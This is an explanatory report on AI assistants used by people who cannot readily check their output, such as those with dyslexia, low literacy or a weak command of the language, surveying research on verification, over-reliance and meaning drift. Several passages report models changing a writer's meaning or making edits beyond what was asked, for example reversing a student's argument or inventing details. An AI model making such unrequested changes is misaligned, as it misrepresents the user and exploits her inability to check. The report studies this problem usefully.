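# AI assistants for users who cannot readily check the output

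## Users who cannot check an assistant's work

Some people who ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT to write, correct, translate or simplify text cannot readily tell whether the result is right. The main reasons are dyslexia, low literacy and a weak command of the language, which are often also why they ask for help. Research on the problem comes from the study of reading and spelling, from machine translation, and from AI alignment, which is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want.

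An invented example contains most of the difficulty. A tenant with dyslexia drafts a letter to her landlord and asks an assistant to fix the spelling. She wrote "I can not pay before Friday", and the assistant returns "I cannot pay on Friday". Joining "can not" into "cannot" is the kind of correction she asked for, but replacing "before" with "on" changes her meaning. She meant that Friday was the earliest day she could pay, and the landlord will now read that she can't pay that day. A spellchecker would pass either sentence, because both are grammatical and neither contains a misspelt word.

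### The steps of checking

To catch the second change, the tenant has to do five things:

1. Read the output, down to its prepositions.
2. Recall what she meant, which is that her wages arrive on Friday.
3. Compare the two.
4. Judge the difference. "Cannot" for "can not" is harmless, and "on" for "before" could cost her a late fee.
5. Repair the sentence, by restoring her own wording or finding a better one.

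*Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia* (O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues, 2020) cites models of revision in which the writer evaluates a text and then detects, diagnoses and corrects its errors. In these models, detection covers reading, recalling and comparing. Separating those three steps is useful here because a user can be bad at one and good at the other two. Users also don't notice a failure at an early step. If the tenant misreads "on" as "before", she will recall her meaning correctly, compare correctly and conclude that the letter is fine. A user who gets stuck at the repair step at least knows that something is wrong and can ask for help.

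Software can take over some of these steps and leave others with the user. O'Rourke and colleagues had 18 British undergraduates with dyslexia and 18 without type two 15-minute essays in Microsoft Word 2013, one with the spellchecker on and one with it off. The spellchecker underlines any word missing from its dictionary and offers a list of replacements, so the writer needs only to recognise the right word. In the dyslexic students' essays, the spellchecker reduced misspellings from 4.35% of words to 0.03%, but correctly spelled wrong words rose from 0.39% to 0.98%, or two to three per essay. The rate of these wrong words hardly changed among students without dyslexia. One student with dyslexia wrote of people attempting "mental arrhythmia", almost certainly meaning arithmetic. The researchers suggest that students sometimes picked the wrong word from the list, or clicked on the first suggestion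 without reading it carefully.

They regard the problem as rare, and the essays had far fewer errors overall with the spellchecker than without it. But any dictionary lookup can find the errors that disappeared, while only someone reading for meaning will notice the ones that replaced them. The tenant's letter has a worse form of the same problem, because the assistant inserted "on" without her choosing it from a list.

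### Three groups of users

The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) defines dyslexia as a learning disability that involves difficulty in reading words, spelling them, or both. The difficulty may be with accuracy or speed, and it persists under teaching that works for the person's peers. Dyslexia varies in degree, with no natural line between people who have it and people who don't, so any prevalence figure depends on the chosen cutoff. Carroll, Holden and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*, say reported rates range from about 5% to 20%. A meta-analysis, *Prevalence of Developmental Dyslexia in Primary School Children*, pooled studies up to June 2021 and estimated that 7.1% of primary school children worldwide have dyslexia. That is a reasonable first guess for adults too, since dyslexia usually lasts.

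For these users the trouble starts with reading the output and returns at the repair. Carroll and colleagues polled a panel of researchers, specialist teachers, psychologists and people with dyslexia, and the panel agreed that adults differ. Some still have problems reading individual words. Others mainly read and write slowly and spell badly. An adult of the first kind may take in the wrong word. One of the second kind will probably get the word right if she reads the whole letter with care, but a careful reading costs her more time than it costs other people, and she turned to the assistant partly to save time. Small words are a known weak spot in writing, at least. *Confronting Lexical Choice and Error Distribution in Written French* quotes a report on dyslexia in higher education that lists confusion of words such as "which" and "with" among students' difficulties, along with words left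 out under pressure. The tenant's letter turns on a word of about that size. (How often such readers catch errors is a matter for measurement, and the next section takes it up.)

Low literacy means a limited ability to use written text, whatever the cause. The standard measure comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which tests adults aged 16 to 65 and sorts them into levels. According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and organised lists when the information is clearly indicated. Those below Level 1 can at best understand short, simple sentences. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts 31% of adults at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, ranging from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile. Of that group, 64%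 are weak in both subjects and 20% in literacy alone, according to a companion chapter, the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* These figures imply that about 26% of adults have low literacy, which makes this the largest of the three groups by a wide margin.

Most of these adults can read a sentence. The OECD showed them single sentences, asked whether each made sense, and found that adults with low skills answered most items correctly. They were less reliable than other readers and slower, with adults at Level 1 taking around six seconds per sentence and those at the highest levels around four. The OECD's explanation is that fluent readers recognise words automatically, which leaves working memory free for meaning, while other readers use it for decoding. If so, these adults are most likely to struggle with comparing what a text says with what it was supposed to say.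 A tenant in this group could well read "I cannot pay on Friday" correctly if somebody pointed to it. In a full-page letter, she has to decode every sentence while remembering what each one was supposed to mean, and she doesn't know which sentences most need checking.

The third group is people working in a language they know poorly. There is no good figure for how common this is, only figures for related groups. In the OECD survey, 1.7% of respondents took only a "doorstep interview", a short questionnaire in 43 languages for people who could not manage the main one, mostly because of language. This understates the group because it leaves out people who could get through a questionnaire in the local language but could not write a formal letter in it, and because Sweden used interpreters and so contributed nobody. Counting everyone with a different first language overstates it, since 54%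 of adults in Singapore took the test in a language other than their first and many of them read it very well. The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* finds low skills in literacy or numeracy among 52% of foreign-born adults and 27% of native-born ones, but this comparison does not separate the effect of language from those of schooling and age.

A person can be well educated and still have a poor command of the language. Of the people who took the doorstep interview, 31% had a post-secondary qualification. Such people have no trouble decoding letters or holding an argument in mind, though they do read more slowly. Among adults with low skills, non-native speakers took a median of 7.5 seconds per test sentence, compared with 5.4 for native speakers. They are more likely to fail at the fourth step. A tenant with weak English may notice that "before" has become "on" but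 not know whether the two words are equivalent in that sentence. She may reasonably suppose that the assistant changed her word because it was wrong.

The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. For example, a migrant with dyslexia who writes to a landlord in English has to deal with both dyslexia and a foreign language. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* compared the English writing of adults with and without dyslexia and found more spelling errors in the dyslexic group, but no difference in grammar, punctuation or errors of meaning.

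### What the user knows and what she cannot see

None of this means the tenant is confused about her rent. The International Dyslexia Association notes that general intelligence has little to do with the nature of word-level difficulties, and O'Rourke and colleagues cite a study in which children with dyslexia who dictated their essays did no worse than their peers. For *I'm Never Happy with What I Write* (2018), Reynolds and Wu interviewed 11 Americans with dyslexia about using Facebook. One, a college student, had the ideas but said "it's just a struggle for me to put it down into words".

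Reynolds and Wu then surveyed people with and without dyslexia. Among respondents who found writing harder than reading, 35% of those with dyslexia named spelling as their main obstacle and 19% named coming up with something to say, compared with 16% and 41% of those without dyslexia. Only 37 people with dyslexia answered that question, and because each could choose only one obstacle, the result does not show that ideas come easily to them. It does suggest that for many, the main difficulty is putting what they mean into writing.

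The usual problem for these users is that they cannot tell what the output says. This is true of *writing tasks*, in which the user supplies the meaning and the assistant supplies or corrects the words. Examples include letters, forms, job applications and translations out of the user's own language. Whether a tenant's letter is right depends on what she meant to say, which she knows. If a friend read her a sentence that misstated it, she might well object at once.

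In *reading tasks*, by contrast, the user may fully understand the output but cannot read the source to check it. Suppose the landlord replies with two pages of legal English and the tenant asks for a plain summary or a translation into her first language. A summary that omits the sentence about a late fee will seem clear and complete to her, and rereading it or hearing it read aloud will not help. She can notice only errors that conflict with something she already knows, such as the amount of her rent. A remedy that works for writing tasks may therefore do nothing for reading tasks. Many errands involve both, as when the tenant has to understand the landlord's letter before she can answer it.

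### Terms

The *verification gap* is the difference between the errors in an output and those its user can detect with the skills, time and tools at hand. It depends on the situation as much as on the person. One woman Reynolds and Wu interviewed had her son proofread almost everything she wrote on Facebook, so her gap was presumably small while he was at home.

The terms *fluency* and *adequacy* come from the evaluation of machine translation. Fluency is how well formed a text reads, and adequacy is how fully it keeps the meaning of its source, which for an edited letter is the user's draft. "I cannot pay on Friday" is fully fluent but badly inadequate. *Meaning drift* is a change in what a text claims, implies or commits its author to, introduced by an edit that was not meant to change it. If the tenant had asked the assistant to move the date, the same wording would not count as drift.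 A later section covers how much drift assistants introduce.

*Reliance* means acting on the output, and *trust* is an attitude towards it. The tenant relies on the assistant when she posts the letter. She may do so with little trust because the rent is due and nobody else is around to help, so a survey of trust is a poor guide to reliance. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting output that is right and rejecting or checking output that is wrong. Posting the letter with "on Friday" in it is *over-reliance*. Throwing away a sound correction because she cannot tell whether it is sound would be *under-reliance*, which can also do harm. Of the survey respondents with dyslexia who had received negative comments on their writing on Facebook, 22% told Reynolds and Wu that they posted less afterwards, and a tenant who sends no letter may be worse off than one who sends a clumsy one.

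### Approval as evidence

In discussions of alignment, the person an assistant acts for is called its *principal*. People usually judge whether an assistant has served its principal by whether the principal is satisfied, and developers use such signals in training. These signals are more useful when the principal responds very differently to good and bad work.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of an assistant's edited letters are sound and 10% contain a drifted sentence. A careful reader approves 95% of the sound letters and 20% of the drifted ones. Her approval multiplies the odds that a letter is sound by 95/20, or 4.75, which raises the probability from 90% to about 98%. The tenant also approves 95% of the sound letters, but she approves 90% of the drifted ones. Her approval multiplies the odds by only 95/90, which raises the probability from 90% to about 90.5%. She may be as sincerely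 pleased as the careful reader, but her approval is almost no evidence that the letter is sound.

Since the tenant's approval is such weak evidence, an assistant could instead aim for what she would approve if she could read the output as easily as she can recall what she meant. This standard is fairly definite for writing tasks, because she knows when she can pay. In reading tasks she has no such knowledge, so the assistant has to be faithful to the source document on her behalf.

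One worry about this standard is that it invites the assistant to decide what she would "really" want. If she wrote a blunt letter, she may have meant it to be blunt. Difficulty with spelling is no evidence of poor judgement about landlords, and it doesn't entitle an assistant to soften her tone or improve her argument. Another worry is the effort of checking. Every check requires reading, which she finds hard, so she may sensibly accept some risk of error to do less of it. That choice is hers, but she can make it only if she knows that an assistant asked to fix her spelling might also change the day she gave for the rent.

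## What users notice and miss when they check text

To count the errors a reader misses, researchers need to know how many the text contained, so they insert some on purpose, called *planted errors*. The most useful experiment of this kind concerns machine translation and the general public. It did not recruit people with dyslexia or low literacy, but most of its participants were in roughly the same position as the tenant when she gets her landlord's letter in translation.

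### Translations from a half-known language

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors were asked to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four trials, they saw a short Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and picked which of two photographs showed the place in the message. They also rated their confidence in that choice, then learned whether it was right.

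The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. Each visitor saw only one kind of error. Some saw fluency errors, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a sentence about seeing a stringed instrument in a display case. Others saw adequacy errors, which were irrelevant to the choice of photograph for some visitors and made the wrong photograph seem right for others. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, referring to a patch of floor near a lift. The translation had "Write" instead of "I stepped on", which fit the other photograph, of sticky notes on a wall.

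| Visitor's Spanish | Number of visitors | Awkward English | Wrong meaning, harmless to the choice | Wrong meaning, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | Missed | Missed | Missed, and chose worse |
| Some | 353 | Noticed | Missed | Missed, and chose worse |
| High | 36 | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed, and chose as well as usual |

"Noticed" here means that the group as a whole rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones. Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English that did them no harm but missed the errors that led them to the wrong photograph. They did not know enough Spanish to compare the meaning of the two texts.

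The most surprising result is that visitors without Spanish did not appear to notice even the awkward English. Native English speakers had spotted those faults from the English alone when the researchers tested the material, and about 90% of the museum visitors reported a high command of English. Perhaps visitors who could not read the Spanish assumed that the original was odd too. The group was also small. Its 63 people were split across three kinds of fault, so only about 21 saw each kind, and a group of that size could notice some errors without producing a significant difference. It is therefore safer to conclude that these visitors noticed less, rather than nothing. The finding for people with some Spanish is more reliable because it comes from more than five times as many visitors.

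### Relying without believing

Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they had no way to assess them and did not know what else to do, rather than because they believed them to be right. Visitors with less Spanish were less confident in their choices but still went along with misleading translations. When asked how they had judged the translations, visitors who had lost points to misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but comparing did not help those who knew too little Spanish to do it.

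The task favoured that conclusion. Visitors had to pick a photograph and could not ask the writer what she meant, so their only sensible option was to rely on the translation, whereas a tenant with a bilingual neighbour could ask the neighbour. The stakes were also trivial, which may have made visitors careless, although people who volunteer for a language experiment probably look harder at a translation than most people. Still, the explanation fits the tenant well. Telling her to be more sceptical would not give her a way to check.

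The tenant also can't count on feeling uneasy when the text contains an error. In the experiment, visitors' confidence did not differ significantly by the kind of error they met, or by whether they met one at all. Afterwards, those who had met awkward English were slightly less willing to use the system again (2.81 on a five-point scale) than those who had met harmless errors of meaning (3.00). Visitors misled by errors scored 2.90, but they knew about the errors only because the experimenters told them they had chosen the wrong photograph. In ordinary use, the tenant may never learn that an error was what annoyed her landlord.

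### Checking with both texts in hand

A good command of both languages protected the museum visitors, but it does not always protect people, even when they have time and instructions to look for mistakes. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) had ChatGPT translate an Australian state government's earthquake instructions into Spanish and Chinese. The English text says not to use a doorway (as shelter) unless it is close and can bear a load. The Spanish version used *puerta*, which normally means a door.

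The researchers first gave the Spanish text alone to 55 undergraduates in Tarragona, all fluent in Spanish, and asked them to read it as people who might need it. Only 44% understood that they should not shelter under a door frame. Most of the others thought they should not walk through a doorway, or should not open a door. The students then received the English original, learned that ChatGPT had written the Spanish text, and revised the Spanish by hand. 13% of them changed *puerta*.

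Ayvazyan and colleagues think the rest probably did not see the problem. Or the English may have made the Spanish look better than it was. Once a reviser knows that the sentence is about shelter, *puerta* followed by words about strong support seems clear enough. If so, knowing the intended meaning can make errors harder to notice. The tenant could have the same problem with her own letter, because she knows what she meant to say about Friday and may read that meaning into a sentence that no longer says it.

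The 13% applies to one word in one text, so it is not a general catch rate. The researchers had cut that text from 892 words to 442 to bring the doubtful passages closer together. More students, 31%, revised a vague Spanish rendering of "drop to the ground". The students were still learners, and a professional reviser might have done better. Even so, the students had more advantages than any of the users in this report, because they knew both languages, had both texts, and had been asked to find faults.

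Some students rejected a correction even when they saw it. When ChatGPT revised its own work, it replaced *puerta* with the Spanish for "door frame". Of the students who had left the word alone, 46% admitted they should have thought of that, but 30% called the change unjustified. A parallel group of 62 master's students in Melbourne, native speakers of Chinese, were too ready to accept ChatGPT's revision. Its Chinese for the doorway instruction was still ambiguous, yet 44% of them judged it better than their own revision. The researchers suspect that its natural style hid the vagueness. By April 2025, ChatGPT had stopped making the *puerta* mistake, even when asked for a plain translation, so the experiment is now better evidence about people who revise translations than about the software.

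### Readers with dyslexia and the work of choosing

The evidence for dyslexia is less direct. In the spellcheck experiment described earlier, O'Rourke and colleagues counted the errors left in finished essays but did not record how each one arose. As a rough estimate from their figures, about one correction in seven went wrong if all the extra wrong words in the essays of students with dyslexia came from picking the wrong replacement. A 1996 experiment that they cite makes this plausible. In it, 27 American children with learning disabilities used a spellchecker, and in 18% of cases they failed to identify the right word in the list of suggestions.

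Spelling also takes up attention that a writer could give to meaning. O'Rourke and colleagues cite a 2007 study of adults writing without a spellchecker, in which spelling accounted for 28% of revisions by those with dyslexia and under 2% by other writers. The adults with dyslexia still misspelt about 8% of their words. In O'Rourke's experiment, a spellchecker did not help them improve the rest of the text, at least within 15 minutes. Raters who saw the essays with all spelling corrected scored those written with the tool no higher than those written without it. Her participants were university students, who may have milder difficulties than most adults with dyslexia.

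AI writing tools suggest sentences, not just single words as a spellchecker does. The first close look at how adults with dyslexia cope with these suggestions predates ChatGPT. *LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype email editor from Google that ran on LaMDA, a language model of the time. The editor could list the main idea of each paragraph, propose a subject line, suggest changes to a passage, or rewrite it according to an instruction such as "to be more formal". It could also read its suggestions aloud.

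Nineteen adults in the United States and Canada, 14 of them with a formal diagnosis, tried the system over video calls. After a demonstration, each spent 25 minutes writing real emails while thinking aloud, then answered questions. They generally liked the system and rated its usefulness 5.5 out of 7 on average, but 13 complained of inaccurate or irrelevant rewrites. One rewrite mentioned a "nice patio" that the participant had never written about. He discarded it but wondered whether he would catch the next invented detail. Another participant was writing to tell someone they would not be invited, and the system produced the subject line "Invitation to" followed by the person's name. Two people noticed that rewrites had dropped important details.

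These complaints come from participants who caught the errors. Goodman and colleagues did not plant errors or count the ones that slipped through, so the study does not measure what share the participants missed. It does help explain why they might miss some. The participant who found the invented patio needed only to remember his own email, but tone was harder to check. Another man could read the words but couldn't judge differences in tone. He said that professional, casual and romantic versions of the same sentence would all look the same to him. If the system claimed to make a sentence more businesslike, he said, "I'm going to accept whatever you're offering me".

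LaMPost returned up to 15 suggestions at a time, partly so that writers would stay in charge of the result, but 12 participants objected to the number. The students with dyslexia in O'Rourke's experiment averaged about 134 words a minute on a reading test. At that speed, reading 15 versions of a 60-word paragraph once takes nearly seven minutes. LaMPost's participants suggested three to five options instead, although some valued a long list because so many of the suggestions were bad.

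Most participants nonetheless felt in control, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, and several explained that they made the final decision themselves. They did, but people can make the final decision and still decide badly. If a user can't tell the suggested rewrites apart, picking one doesn't test whether it is faithful.

Current assistants invent details far less often than LaMDA did, but checking their output still requires just as much reading. There is little published evidence on how adults with dyslexia do this checking with today's assistants. Two papers from 2026 deal mainly with producing text for such readers. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* tests prompts on 2,000 news articles. *Beyond Simplification*, on adapting educational texts, draws on feedback from specialists, one of whom observed that dyslexic readers may understand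 the idea in a dense text but need more time to decode the text and keep track of it. The paper concludes that tests should measure time and effort as well as correct answers. By that measure, a reader who takes twenty minutes to catch an error has checked less successfully than one who takes two.

### Editing an AI draft until it feels right

Fluent writers can also miss tone and style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, by Baumler, Bao and colleagues, studied 81 people recruited online without regard to reading difficulties. They worked on texts where a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four others, the participant listed some details, an OpenAI model turned them into a draft, and the participant edited it to sound more like their own writing.

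The researchers measured style with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, which tend to be similar for texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own style, but they remained closer to AI-written text than to anything the participant had written alone. Participants did not notice this and rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

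Baumler and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure to notice or a sign that the software measures things writers don't care about. They also point out that participants wrote the edited and unaided texts for different tasks, so some of the measured distance may come from the task. If a writer is content with how her vows sound, she hasn't necessarily missed an error. But the result counts against using "it sounds like me" as a check, because participants regained the feeling of authorship after a round of editing even though much of the AI's wording remained.

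These participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, even though the model had worked from details they had just typed, but nobody knows how many factual errors they missed. The drafts were only about 150 words long, the participants had to spend at least two minutes on each, and nothing suggests that they found reading hard.

### Low literacy

There is even less evidence on adults with low literacy. The closest thing to a test of checking is the OECD's exercise with single sentences, which asked only whether a sentence made sense. An assistant's errors usually do make sense as sentences, such as "I cannot pay on Friday" written for a user who can.

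*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, but recruited them through social media and through university and professional networks, and 85% had tertiary education. The researchers describe the sample as probably the most advantaged users in those countries. Field studies that watch people with low literacy check what a voice or text assistant tells them would be far more informative, but there seem to be few or none. Claims about how people with low literacy check AI output are therefore mostly extrapolated from other readers.

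### How often people check

In three studies, most users said they check AI output. Oyemike and colleagues found that 84.6% of respondents cross-checked it against an outside source. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students agreed that verification was part of their practice. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) reports that between 93% and 100% of students who used AI on an assignment checked the output in some way, most often by reasoning through it themselves.

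Other figures are much lower. An industry survey by the consultancy EY, which *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites, found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Oyemike and colleagues counted as a verifier anyone who named an outside source, however rarely they used it, and the typical respondent named only one. People, especially students, also like to give the answer that sounds responsible.

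*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from real English-language conversations. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be right or wrong. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for support or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on. This figure measures how often users visibly question an answer, so it leaves out those who checked elsewhere without mentioning it and those who read the answer and left without replying. A language model sorted the replies, and its accuracy is only partly known because one person reviewed a sample of the replies it had labelled as checks or challenges.

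The variation between conversations may be more informative than the average. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that opened with a writing request. Faulty code often fails to run, which alerts the user, whereas a letter with the wrong day in it looks finished. Writers may also fix small errors in their own document without telling the assistant. Either way, the logs give little reason to expect users to point out errors in edited text unprompted.

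Users can also check text without being able to judge its accuracy. The students in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* endorsed verification more readily than they reported getting better at evaluating accuracy. One student consulted authoritative sources for data and citations but described their own judgement as "not yet that strong". Similarly, the museum visitors compared the Spanish text with the English without being able to read Spanish.

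Most of the checks in these surveys are also checks of facts. Google was the main tool for 64.5% of the respondents in Kenya and Nigeria, and the students whose ChatGPT logs appear in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) compared answers with lecture notes and textbooks. The tenant could use a search engine to check a claim about housing law, but not to check whether the letter still says what she meant, because the only records of that are her draft and her memory. A user's own knowledge is often the best check available. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images and read documents, describes a participant who knew the subject and so caught a wrong measurement that the system had given with no sign of doubt.

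### What checking costs

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), which draws on interviews with regular users of language models, notes that an assistant saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working. One participant stopped using AI to find research papers because sifting out the invented ones took as long as searching without it. This was a reasonable decision, since the participant could recognize the invented papers and compare the time each method took.

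In the Kenyan and Nigerian survey, respondents who complained of slow or weak connections cross-checked a little less than others (80.7% against 87.2%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a plausible cause is that looking something up needs the same poor connection. Assistants also tend to leave users to look things up themselves. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they studied invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% included a web address.

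Reading takes up most of the time slow readers spend checking text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fluent writer needs 15 minutes for a letter to the landlord and the tenant needs 40. With an assistant, each spends 5 minutes explaining what to write. The fluent writer then checks the result in 2 minutes, while the tenant, who has to compare it line by line with her draft, takes 15. The assistant still saves her more time, 20 minutes against 8. But she also has more reason to post the letter unchecked, because skipping the check would save her another 15 minutes and the fluent writer only 2, and because she is less likely to find the error if she does check.

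## How edits and simplifications change meaning

An assistant can change the meaning of a text by misinterpreting a misspelt draft, correcting things that were not wrong, pulling the wording or the opinion towards what it usually writes, or dropping a small word such as "not" or "perhaps". Plain-language versions carry a further risk because they have to leave things out. If the user keeps sending the same text back for more edits, small changes can add up.

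### Misread drafts

Misspellings make a text harder for an assistant to work from. Price and Wu (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how four commercial systems (Amazon, Google, Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) translate misspelled text from English into French. They added three kinds of error common in dyslexic writing to standard test sentences. They concentrated on versions with errors in 10–20% of words, the rate earlier research had found in real texts by people with dyslexia.

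| Planted error | Example | Effect on the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Confused letters | "abouf" for "about" | Slowest rise in wrong words, though Google and Azure struggled more than the other two |
| Words that sound alike | "won" for "one" | Fastest rise in wrong words |
| Other easily confused words | "export" for "expert" | More harmful than confused letters for every system except Azure |

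On clean text, the systems scored between 0.429 (GPT-3.5) and 0.469 (Google) on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The scores fell almost linearly as the share of altered words grew, with GPT-3.5's falling the least.

The real-word errors probably do more damage because nothing marks them as errors. "Abouf" is not a word, so a system can tell that it should be something else, but "export" is a real word with the wrong meaning. This is a problem for people who run a spellchecker before they turn to an assistant, because the correctly spelled wrong words that remained in O'Rourke's experiment are the kind that most of these translation systems handle worst.

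When a system recovers well from bad spelling, its failures can be harder to notice. When Price and Wu misspelled the end of "The technology is there to do it" as "do ti", GPT-3.5 produced a fluent French sentence about technology hitting something head on. A user who doesn't know French has no reason to suspect it. Google and Azure were more likely to copy a misspelling into the translation, as they did with "American Cavil Liberties Union". That translation is worse by most measures, but a French reader would see that something had gone wrong.

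Price and Wu also collected 170 real sentences from a Reddit forum on dyslexia and corrected them by hand, which changed 15.3% of the words. All four systems translated the corrected sentences differently from the originals. The wording changed most in ChatGPT's translations, and the meaning changed most in Amazon's.

The audit dates from August 2024, when GPT-3.5 was already an old model. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a paper on scrambled words, summarises tests in which GPT-4 handled misspellings better than the other models and nearly as well as people. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites work in which a few typing errors substantially reduced models' performance on reasoning tasks. Current assistants probably correct most ordinary misspellings, but they can't correct an error that makes sense in context. If the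 tenant types "I am now able to pay" when she means "not able", even a careful human editor would leave it alone unless something else in the letter contradicted it.

### Correcting more than the errors

Researchers on grammar correction distinguish two kinds of edit. A *minimal edit* corrects errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation and leaves all other wording alone. A *fluency edit* may also change vocabulary and restructure sentences so that the text sounds as if a native speaker wrote it. Suppose the tenant writes, "The heating stop three week ago and I been cold since." These are invented examples of each:

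- **Minimal edit:** "The heating stopped three weeks ago and I have been cold since."
- **Fluency edit:** "The heating has been unreliable for the past three weeks, leaving the flat uncomfortably cold."

The second version reads better, but it describes a heating system that stopped as one that works now and then, which could matter a lot in a dispute about repairs. Fluency edits can be useful, and someone applying for an office job may want them. But they create more chances for the meaning to change, and they leave the user with more changes to compare.

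Language models tend to make fluency edits even when the user asks only for corrections. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, measured this on essays by learners of English that human annotators had already corrected. They report two figures. *Precision* is the share of the model's changes that match the annotators' corrections, and *recall* is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model also made. The two combine into a single score:

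F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

This formula gives precision more weight than recall because, according to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), researchers consider a wrong change to a language learner's text worse than a missed error.

With a plain instruction to fix grammar and spelling, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision of about 53%, meaning that annotators had not made nearly half of the changes it made. Precision rose to 74% when Karpo and Chernodub told the model to make minimal edits, listed 25 permitted types of error, gave examples, and submitted 15 sentences at a time. A prompt refined by repeated testing on a smaller model from the same family raised precision to 82%, about the same as the best system trained specially for the task.

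These figures do not count changes of meaning. Many of the unmatched changes would be harmless synonyms, and a change that matches the annotators' correction can still misrepresent the writer. But the figures show that "fix my spelling and grammar", which is roughly what the tenant asked for, leaves the assistant a lot of discretion over what to change. They also show that instructions few users would think to write can remove much of that discretion.

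Restraint has a cost. When Karpo and Chernodub told Claude Opus 4.6 to make minimal, precise edits and not to rephrase, its precision on a separate set of essays rose from 58% to 70%, but its recall fell from 51% to 31%. A fluent writer can pick up the leftover errors herself, while the tenant went to the assistant because she can't. For her, a missed error may mean a letter that looks careless, and a wrong change may mean a promise she never made. (A later section takes up which changes the assistant should make and which deserve a flag.)

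A grammar model can sometimes stay much closer to the writer's text with only a small loss in measured quality. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) compares two versions of one model, a "strict" one that makes few changes and a "creative" one that makes more. In English, the strict version scored 0.938 on an automatic quality measure and the creative version scored 0.946.

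Another way to limit over-correction is to use the model's inconsistency. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, have a model correct the same sentence eight times and keep only the edits that recur often enough. In their illustration, every version changes "go" to "goes", but the word "everyday" appears in too few versions to be kept. This works because real errors usually have one obvious correction, while there are many ways to embellish a sentence. The method won't remove an unwanted change that the model makes every time.

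Voting helped most on website text that contained few errors, where it raised a small Llama model's precision from 20% to 38% but lowered its recall from 62% to 33%. The low initial precision makes sense, because a model that always changes something will make mostly needless changes to a text with few errors. For the same reason, running an already corrected letter through the assistant "just to be sure" is likely to produce few useful corrections and introduce new risks.

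### Essays revised by students and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' revisions of essays with the writers' own. University students wrote the 86 essays, which argued for or against self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student then received comments from an expert and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) to revise.

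The models were told to improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. The "complete" and "expand" instructions produced the largest shifts, but the models also changed the essays a good deal when told to be restrained. When asked for minimal edits, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. When asked for general improvements, they used 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns, so asking for minimal edits made only a modest difference. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

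Under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku reversed one student's reason for doubting that America is ready for self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", dropped "perhaps", and added that America will be ready once it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edited sentence is grammatical, but its reason no longer supports its conclusion that America is not ready.

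The expert comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar also received advice on improving the argument. This probably explains only a minority of the changes under the restrained instructions, if any, because Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the models without the comments and found larger shifts in emotional language. All three models were also the smaller, cheaper kind, and a company's best model may follow a restrictive instruction better.

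### Changed meaning or changed style?

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models changed the essays' meaning, but most of their numbers come from measures that cannot separate meaning from style.

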